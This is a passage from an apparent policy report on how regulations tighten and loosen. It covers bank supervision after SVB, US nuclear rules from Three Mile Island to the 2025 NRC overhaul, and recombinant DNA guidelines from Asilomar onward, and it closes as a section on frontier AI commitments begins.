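Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's head of bank supervision in 2025, hired a consulting firm, Starling, to re-examine the supervision of SVB. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators objected that Bowman had voted for the looser rules and now wanted to shift the blame. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the preliminary findings that Bowman announced that September. According to these findings, supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but held back because inaction felt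 safer for their careers. Bowman said that the 2018 law had not caused the delays.

The Fed has not released the full Starling report. According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the preliminary findings assessed three earlier government reviews. Both sides agree that supervisors were too slow. But even if a cautious culture explains the whole delay, SVB also had fewer rules to meet, as the table shows.

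### Capital rules and the consumer bureau by 2026

SVB's failure did not produce lasting new rules. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements by about 16 percent for the affected bank companies. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in 2024 the Fed outlined a version that would have raised requirements by 9 percent for the largest banks. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomes the milder proposals that replaced the 2023 plan in March 2026. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Fed would finish the milder proposals shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

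Bowman also wants to adjust the Fed's dollar thresholds every five years. A fixed dollar threshold gets stricter over time because inflation and growth push more banks over it, much as fixed computing thresholds in AI laws cover more models as training runs grow. Indexing the dollar thresholds would prevent this. But Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed also plans to raise some thresholds so that banks can grow larger before tougher standards apply.

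Other changes needed no new law either. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6 to 1 to average stress test results over two years and to seek public comment each year on the tests' scenarios and models, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 percent.

Weak enforcement and lost funding have eroded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though its legal powers are almost unchanged. Dodd-Frank created the bureau to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans, and let it draw its budget from the Fed so that a hostile Congress could not cut off its money in the annual budget. The Supreme Court upheld this funding in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work, and the administration later tried to dismiss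 about 90 percent of them, though lawsuits delayed the dismissals. That July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. The administration then argued that the Fed had no profits to fund it with, and Vought asked for more money in January 2026 only after a judge had rejected that argument.

### Fading attention and the parts that lasted

The law professor John Coffee called this pattern the "regulatory sine curve" in 2012. After a crash, the public is angry enough for advocates of stricter rules to overcome the banks' opposition. Voters then turn to other matters, while the banks keep their lobbyists and lawyers working on details that few other people follow.

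This describes the 2018 law well. It explains Glass-Steagall's end less well, because the public had forgotten the scandals of 1933 long before the Fed reinterpreted the law in 1987. The separation of commercial and investment banking lasted those decades largely because one organised industry defended it against another. The economist Luigi Zingales later argued that this rivalry had been one of the law's main benefits. Commercial banks, investment banks and insurers used to lobby against each other, and after repeal they had more interests in common.

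SVB's collapse drew public attention to bank regulation, but that attention faded quickly. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and within two days the government promised to protect all of them. The promise calmed the panic and probably removed much of the pressure for reform. Congress, where each party controlled one house, did not change the $250 billion threshold.

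Deposit insurance has expanded while other banking rules have been loosened. It began in 1934 with a limit of $2,500 per depositor, worth roughly $60,000 today, and the limit is now $250,000. Congress kept the insurance after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, which cost taxpayers more than $120 billion, but tightened capital rules and required regulators to close weak banks sooner. Households understand what the insurance does for them, and banks like it because a government guarantee attracts deposits. No organised group has much reason to seek its repeal. People demand more of it during a panic, and Congress last raised the limit during the crisis of 2008.

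The same 1933 act's limits on the interest banks could pay depositors did not last. They were price controls, and when inflation rose in the 1970s, savers moved their money to funds that paid more. Congress began phasing out most of the limits in 1980, and Dodd-Frank removed the last major one.

Deposit insurance has lasted with the support of the banks that pay for it, which is rare for rules that restrict banks' business. It also makes those restrictions more necessary. Depositors who cannot lose their money have little reason to care how a bank invests it, so regulators have to watch the risks for them.

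## Nuclear power: rules tightened by an accident and reopened by demand for electricity

The owners of American nuclear plants, unlike insured depositors, have a strong reason to watch the risks that others take. They learned this on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident led to stricter federal rules and a system in which the owners inspect one another, and both lasted more than forty years. Congress and two presidents have reopened the federal rules since 2024, mainly because of demand for more electricity.

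### A promoter that also policed reactors

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made the country's nuclear weapons, both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would "inhibit the growth of the industry", and the agency soon drew criticism.

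The criticism grew in the late 1960s, when utilities were ordering reactors several times larger than any in operation. If a large pipe broke in one of them, emergency cooling would have to keep the fuel from melting, and some of the AEC's researchers doubted it would work. At hearings in 1972, several of them said the agency had discouraged them from voicing their doubts. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1971 that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of the law. In 1973 the agency gave in to legal pressure and released an unpublished study from the mid-1960s, which estimated that a worst-case accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

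The AEC had tried to keep its regulators separate from its work promoting nuclear power. It put them under a separate director in 1961, moved them to a different site in 1963 and asked Congress in 1973 to finish the separation. Supporters of nuclear power also wanted the split, because that year's oil embargo made them want an agency devoted to energy research. In October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law dividing the AEC. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the AEC's two successors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research agency that later joined the Department of Energy, opened in January 1975. But the NRC inherited most of the AEC's regulators and its rules, so the split at first changed little about how they worked.

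### What happened at Three Mile Island

The accident began when pumps stopped sending water to the plant's steam generators. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out because a signal had been sent to close the valve, so the operators did not realise that it was still open and cooling water was escaping. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

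The thick building around the reactor stayed intact. People living within fifty miles received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, roughly a tenth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and operators there had also cut back the cooling before they found the problem. The same company had designed both reactors, and one of its engineers had urged it to send out new instructions, but they never reached Three Mile Island.

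President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which blamed people and organisations more than equipment. It found that regulators and companies had come to equate following the rules with being safe, and that some of the AEC's promotional attitude survived at the NRC. Many utility executives had cared mainly about how much power a plant produced. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that they saw nuclear and coal plants as much the same kind of asset.

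The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required an engineer on every shift, larger crews, better control-room displays, new emergency procedures and more training, much of it on simulators. It also stationed inspectors permanently at every plant. Another rule required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a reactor, which gave local governments some power over whether a plant could open. Suffolk County, New York, refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The plant's owner spent more than $5 billion on it and never ran it commercially.

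### Why rival owners inspected each other

The utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff borrowed from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant. It also accredits training programmes and circulates reports of faults, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches everyone.

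The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine anyone or close a plant, so it relies on peer pressure and financial incentives. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the plant operators' chief executives meet once a year in a closed session, where they see their plants ranked. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also attributes its influence to its confidentiality and the effect of its grades on insurance rates.

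Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why companies accepted this. The title comes from the executives' belief that another bad accident at any plant could end the whole industry. They had just seen the NRC delay licences for companies that had no part in Three Mile Island. The law also linked them financially. If an accident costs more than the plant owner's insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, today up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

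Other conditions made cooperation easier. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run its plant. AI developers compete directly, although some writers want them to police each other. The utilities also feared government action. According to the National Academies, the NRC was considering stricter rules on how utilities managed and trained their staff while the industry was developing its own programmes.

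At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from the industry group INPO failed until the government used its power to close the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his complaints to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

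The economists Wolak and Taylor judge that the nuclear industry has managed risk more successfully than banks have, and they give INPO part of the credit. Significant safety problems fell from more than two per reactor in 1985 to about one for every ten reactors by the late 1990s. Plants also ran more reliably, with output rising from less than 60 percent of capacity in 1980 to about 90 percent by the early 2000s. The NRC's new requirements took effect in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

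Critics thought the NRC had handed its job to the industry. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* cites a commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50 percent. No American power reactor has melted down since. If the risk had stayed that high, the chance of forty years without a severe accident would have been one in four, so the record is modest evidence that plants became safer.

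But the industry had a serious near miss in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, counts voluntary self-regulation among the industry's failures. INPO's grades are secret, which makes its work hard for outsiders to judge.

### What the rules cost

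American reactors became far more expensive while the rules tightened. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published a longer history in 2016. They compared reactors by overnight cost, which is the cost of construction without interest. For reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, this cost rose from $600–$900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–$2,500, in 2010 dollars. Of the 51 reactors still under construction when the accident happened, the middle half cost between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt. Critics objected to leaving out interest, which added heavily to the cost of projects that took ten years or more.

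Costs had therefore roughly tripled before the accident. Regulation may still have contributed, because the AEC and NRC were already adding requirements in the early 1970s. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that new requirements during that decade increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Requirements often changed after construction had begun, so crews had to tear out finished work while interest accumulated. Costs fell in South Korea, which built a series of similar reactors.

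Some of the added equipment may not have improved safety. Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) that each new device interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes dangerously.

The other explanation is poor management and weak demand. Before 1973, electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. It grew much more slowly after the oil crisis, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactor orders before Three Mile Island. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) gives a forecast for the 1990s of 2 percent annual growth in peak demand, which would double it in 35 years. Companies that expected such slow growth had little reason to start a large plant, whatever the rules were.

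Costs also varied widely among companies working under the same federal rules. Florida Power & Light built its second St. Lucie reactor in about six years for $1.4 billion, roughly a quarter of what Shoreham cost. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. These findings don't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of management, because stricter rules require more supervision and can leave crews waiting for approvals.

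More recently, the owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia used a standard design and a simplified licence that the NRC had created to prevent the troubles of the 1970s. The project still finished about seven years late, in 2024, and cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. A rule about aircraft crashes had forced a change to the design, but most of the trouble came from unfinished engineering, faulty parts and inexperienced builders.

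Regulation probably did a lot to make reactors unaffordable in the 1970s, mainly because the rules changed while reactors were being built. But the differences between companies and the experience at Vogtle suggest that looser rules alone would not make reactors cheap.

### What the rules bought

No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial power reactor. But a good record over a few decades is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The Japanese government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, more than five times the cost of the new Vogtle reactors. If the rules and INPO prevented even one accident on that scale, they may have been worth a great deal.

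Closing a reactor has its own dangers if coal replaces it. The economist Edson Severnini studied what happened in the Tennessee Valley after two large nuclear plants shut in the 1980s following stricter inspections. Coal plants replaced most of the lost power, air pollution rose around them, and babies born in the most affected counties weighed less. The NRC's job was to prevent nuclear accidents, so harm of this kind did not count against its decisions.

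Safety and efficiency need not conflict. When many states opened electricity to competition around 2000, utilities sold about half of U.S. reactors to companies that had to compete. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. As with the airlines, ending price control did not require weaker safety rules.

### The coalition that reopened the rules

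American electricity use barely grew for about fifteen years after 2007. In the 2020s it began to rise again, partly because of data centres for AI, and technology companies started looking for large amounts of steady power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, so that its owner could restart it. Amazon and Google made deals with developers of new, smaller reactors.

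Many climate advocates also wanted reactors because they emit no carbon dioxide while running. Martucci (2026), in *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*, calls nuclear power a rare point of agreement between these advocates and the Trump administration. National security officials worried about Russian uranium and about losing reactor exports to Russia and China. Public support for nuclear power also rose in Gallup's polls, from 44 percent in 2016 to 61 percent in 2025.

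This coalition included both left and right, like the one against airline regulation, but it also had rich companies with an immediate interest in the result. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 and the House by 393 to 13, and President Joe Biden signed it that July. It lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission, so that licensing would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear power or its benefits to society.

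President Donald Trump went much further in May 2025. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard to cost. He named AI among the industries that need nuclear power and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The order gave the NRC eighteen months, until 23 November 2026, to rewrite its regulations. The new rules must require a final decision on a new reactor within eighteen months and on extending an old reactor's life within a year. Limits on the fees the NRC can charge are meant to enforce these deadlines. The order also called for staff cuts and a smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts.

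The NRC missed the deadline for most of the major rules. The expected dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracked the NRC's plans as of 1 September.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| New licensing system open to any type of reactor | Final, March 2026 |
| Use of test data from Energy Department and military reactors | Final, October 2026 |
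| Faster hearings when someone contests a licence | Final, October 2026 |
| Fewer reviews by the independent safety panel | Announced November 2026 |
| Licensing of very small reactors | Proposed, final expected January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed, final expected February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed, final expected February 2027 |

The first of these began with a 2019 law, not Trump's order. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies relying on test data must still meet every NRC requirement and explain how a commercial plant differs from the one tested.

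### The NRC's independence

Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with fixed terms so that presidents could not easily control it. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House budget office for review, as other agencies already did. In June he dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, from the office of Rep. Scott Peters, quotes a congressman as saying that more than 400 career staff had left the agency since January 2025, with safety teams among the hardest hit.

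White House review can also slow down a process that is meant to be fast. By September 2026, one minor rule on credit ratings had spent 358 days in review, according to a separate tracker by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

Critics see a return to the conflict of interest that ruined the AEC, since the NRC must now consider the economic and security benefits of building reactors. Deadlines enforced through fees also give it a financial reason to finish a review before it has answered every question. Reformers reply that an agency that counts the dangers of reactors but not those of coal will make bad decisions. They can also cite the construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes nuclear power as a climate solution, reports that the NRC planned 27 months for the review and finished in 18, and credits ordinary improvements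 such as disciplined project management. The faster review makes the new deadline look achievable, but it also suggests that the NRC could speed up without rewriting most of its rules.

### The dispute over small doses of radiation

The most controversial proposal would drop a fifty-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limit. The requirement is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds some cancer risk in proportion to its size. The limit for the public is 100 millirem a year. On a common estimate, if a million people each received that dose once, about 50 would eventually die of cancer because of it, compared with roughly 200,000 who would die of cancer anyway. No survey could detect a difference that small, so regulators have to extrapolate from higher doses.

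Trump's order overstates the case when it says the model lacks a sound scientific basis. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, including at fairly low doses. But even if the model is correct, regulators still have to decide how much it is reasonable to spend on reducing very small risks.

Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, said the principle was fair but had pushed companies into ever stricter measures, and that nobody could agree on what was "reasonable" (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is only removing that ambiguity and leaving the main dose limits unchanged. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists disagrees, warning that other parts of the proposal could allow higher doses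 in some cases, particularly by changing the standards for radioactive emissions (ABC News, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*).

A less noticed proposal from September 2026 would reduce what plants must report about non-emergency events. The valve failure at Davis-Besse in 1977 was such an event, and other plants could have learned from it. INPO would still share reports within the industry, but the public cannot see them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance generally supports the proposal but has concerns about ending some of the reporting.

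The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also worries about how long the new rules will last. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the alliance's president, Judi Greenwald, asks the NRC to publish its staff's advice and the commissioners' votes, and argues that "strong, durable rules" would reassure both developers and the public. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the NRC, has warned that his party's support for nuclear bills could "evaporate" over concerns about the agency's independence.

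That support held through the end of 2026. On 3 December Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up energy projects, which includes four nuclear bills, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*. The law also requires new AI data centres to cover the electricity costs they add, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026). A future president would need Congress to undo those provisions. Most of the NRC's new rules lack that protection, and a later commission could rewrite them the same way.

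## Recombinant DNA: scientists' own rules, relaxed as fears faded

Between 1978 and 1982, the federal government relaxed its rules on gene splicing, largely because scientists decided they had overestimated the danger, whereas it reopened its reactor rules mainly because the country wanted more electricity. Some of those scientists had asked for the gene-splicing rules before the work had hurt anyone. AI researchers have since given similar warnings about harms that have not yet happened.

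### A pause before any accident

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with enzymes and join pieces from different species. They usually inserted the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplied, it copied the foreign DNA too. Scientists could study single genes this way, and they hoped to make bacteria produce useful substances such as insulin.

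Recombinant DNA experiments usually used the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed that part of the work after another scientist telephoned him to object, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The fear was that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory, settle in people and spread cancer genes, toxins or resistance to antibiotics.

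In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They admitted in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Nobody could enforce the pause, which lasted seven months, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed".

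About 150 scientists then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg had chosen the final guest list, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Science for the People, a left-wing group, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed it. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government control, which Fredrickson thinks made them more determined to reach agreement. The next day they voted to resume most work under safeguards, and only four or five were opposed. James Watson, one of the opponents, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions.

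Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that safeguards should match the estimated risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) called for protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved. They described their risk ratings as "interim assignments".

### The 1976 guidelines and whom they bound

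The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that the guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. One was physical containment, which had four levels. P1 required ordinary good laboratory practice, P3 required lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, and P4 required an isolated, specially built facility.

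Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that would do badly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that scientists had grown since the 1920s. For EK2, they had to weaken the bacteria-plasmid system enough that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA in natural conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals or people.

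The table gives the requirements for experiments that used a mixture of all an organism's DNA fragments, which might include unknown harmful genes.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Most plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Nobody had yet produced an EK3 system, so work with human DNA needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including splicing genes for the most powerful toxins and releasing altered organisms into the environment.

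The NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for the research. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards and state their precautions, and their institutions had to set up safety committees. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. The NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

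Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded. Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore them, but Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most chose to comply. AI companies have made similar voluntary promises.

### Cambridge and Congress

The guidelines came out just as the argument reached local politics. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been fighting the university for years over parking and new buildings. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Vellucci held public hearings in the summer of 1976 and asked why such work belonged in one of the country's most crowded cities.

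The city council stopped recombinant DNA research for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. The council made the recommendations law and banned P4 work. Unlike the NIH, the city could bind private companies.

Congress considered going further. Bills introduced in 1977 ranged from licences for laboratories to a complete halt until the risks were assessed. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored the main Senate bill but dropped it that autumn, after scientists lobbied hard against it, arguing that newer evidence showed less danger. Both his bill and the leading House bill cleared committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to report their work to the government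 also failed.

### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. They concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not make it capable of causing one, because decades in the laboratory had left the strain poorly suited to life in the human gut. By October Berg had lowered his estimate of the risk.

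The rules for work on viruses were still in dispute. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) traces the pressure to loosen them to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists. In December 1977, EMBO's representative told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing experiments that American rules still prevented. France had approved work in a P3 laboratory on a virus that required stricter P4 containment in the United States. The next month, American and European virologists met at Ascot in England and concluded that putting viral DNA into bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so.

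The NIH adopted most of the Ascot recommendations in December 1978. Its revised guidelines also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, which reversed the burden of proof. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 work from the guidelines.

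David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary and remove the penalties. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee, which by then included several non-biologists, instead voted 17 to 3 to loosen the rules further but keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

This was justified relaxation, in which the people responsible for a rule loosen it because the danger has turned out smaller than they feared. Unlike in erosion, they change the text publicly and give their reasons. But anyone who dislikes a rule can say that the evidence has changed, so it matters how good the evidence was and who judged it.

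### How good the evidence was

The case for relaxing the K-12 rules was fairly strong. The Falmouth specialists knew more about epidemics than most molecular biologists did, and fewer of them needed looser rules for their own work. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working animal protein.

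The risk experiments came too late to explain the first big relaxation. In work published in 1979, NIH scientists gave mice bacteria containing DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice, but some bacterial viruses carrying two joined copies did when injected. EMBO, which had planned its work partly in the hope of reducing restrictions, tested similar DNA on mouse cells and found that none of it was as infectious as ordinary polyoma DNA. Those results reached EMBO's committee in February 1980, fourteen months after the revised guidelines.

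A Harvard microbiologist on the NIH committee argued in December 1979 that the results did not support the proposed exemption for K-12. Weakened strains had survived in people better than expected, and nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the oxygen-avoiding species that make up most gut bacteria. These objections were reasonable, although a strain would have to do much more than survive for a few days to start an epidemic.

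At first, the lack of accidents was only weak evidence that the research was safe. By 1978 researchers had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies without any sign of harm. Even if they would have noticed any harm, that many studies cannot rule out a risk of about 1 percent per study, and a cancer might take decades to appear. Nearly fifty more years of routine use have made the evidence far stronger.

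The people who judged the viral experiments had more to gain than the Falmouth group. Many were virologists who wanted to do such work, and the organisers did not officially invite Britain's advisory group, which included representatives of laboratory staff and the public. The panel's conclusion has held up, but outsiders would have had better reason to trust it at the time if the panel had been more independent.

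### From gene splicing to gene therapy

The advisory committee survived by taking on new work in the mid-1980s, reviewing proposals to treat patients by giving them new genes. It discussed the proposals in public, whereas the FDA, which also had to approve the trials, reviewed them in private. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee. After receiving 71 written comments from scientists, companies, patient groups and others, the NIH kept the committee but took away its power to approve trials (NIH 1997).

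In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a fairly mild form of a liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then discovered that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious medical problems, although its rules required prompt reports of them all. The death brought new scrutiny of the field and made the committee's public reviews seem more useful again.

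By 2018 the FDA had reviewed hundreds of gene therapy trials, and the NIH considered that its own reviews duplicated the FDA's. It ended them in April 2019 and turned the committee into a general adviser on new biotechnology. The laboratory guidelines remain in force for institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA research, and local committees do most of the checking.

### Rules on risky virus research

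Rules for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous have been much less stable. In 2011, two research groups reported altering bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or deadly.

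The NIH lifted that pause in December 2017, when the health department set up a special review, which examined only a handful of projects. The COVID-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, increased demands for stricter rules. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it did, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. He gave them 120 days to produce the replacement, but they missed the deadline.

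Trump's order again relied on funding, since violators could lose federal research grants for up to five years. It also asked for a plan to cover research done without federal money, which the 1976 guidelines did not cover. Gene-splicing researchers could point to a weak laboratory bacterium, but nobody can offer similar reassurance about a virus altered to spread more easily. Scientists still disagree about whether the benefits of this work are worth the risk, and the rules have depended more on accidents and on who was president.

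### A model or a way to keep outsiders out

*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* gives the usual favourable account, in which the NIH relaxed its guidance as understanding of the risks improved. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, agrees in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks the bigger mistake in 1976 was the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines, which made proposals to change them look almost like violations.

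Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, instead describes interest groups competing for control of the technology. She rejects the idea that policy simply followed the facts, because much was still uncertain when the controls were relaxed and companies had begun to see commercial promise in the field. At Asilomar, scientists had also defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which they were best placed to judge. *Pathogen Security* praises them because "by being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation", which is what critics object to.

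The favourable account is right about the result, but Wright's describes more accurately how the decisions were made. The NIH funded the research and also oversaw its safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated reactors. If the danger had been real but slow to appear, the same people would have faced the same pressure to relax the rules. Walters too sees good arguments for separating funding from oversight in future.

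Some companies came to want regulation, which both accounts treat as something scientists would rather avoid. In 1978 Cambridge repealed its recombinant DNA law by mistake while passing another ordinance. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory there in 1980, it worked with the city to revive the law and extend it to manufacturing. Biogen accepted inspections and fees, and resisted only a yearly public review that might have shut its plant. Another company, the Genetics Institute, had tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no such rules. It gave up when residents objected and the city considered a ban, and later moved to Cambridge. Scheffler counts about ninety communities in the Boston area with their own rules by 2024, most of them adopted after the NIH had relaxed its guidelines.

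## Frontier AI rules from 2023 to 2026: what was made and what was undone

Frontier AI rules, like the rules for recombinant DNA, began with promises from the people doing the work. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their most capable models before release and protect the models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy a model. The promises were not legally binding. Three months later President Joe Biden ordered developers to report such tests to the government, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU later enacted laws. By December 2026 the order had been revoked and Anthropic had dropped its best-known promise. The laws were still in place, but most were very new.

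### The 2023 order and what outlived it

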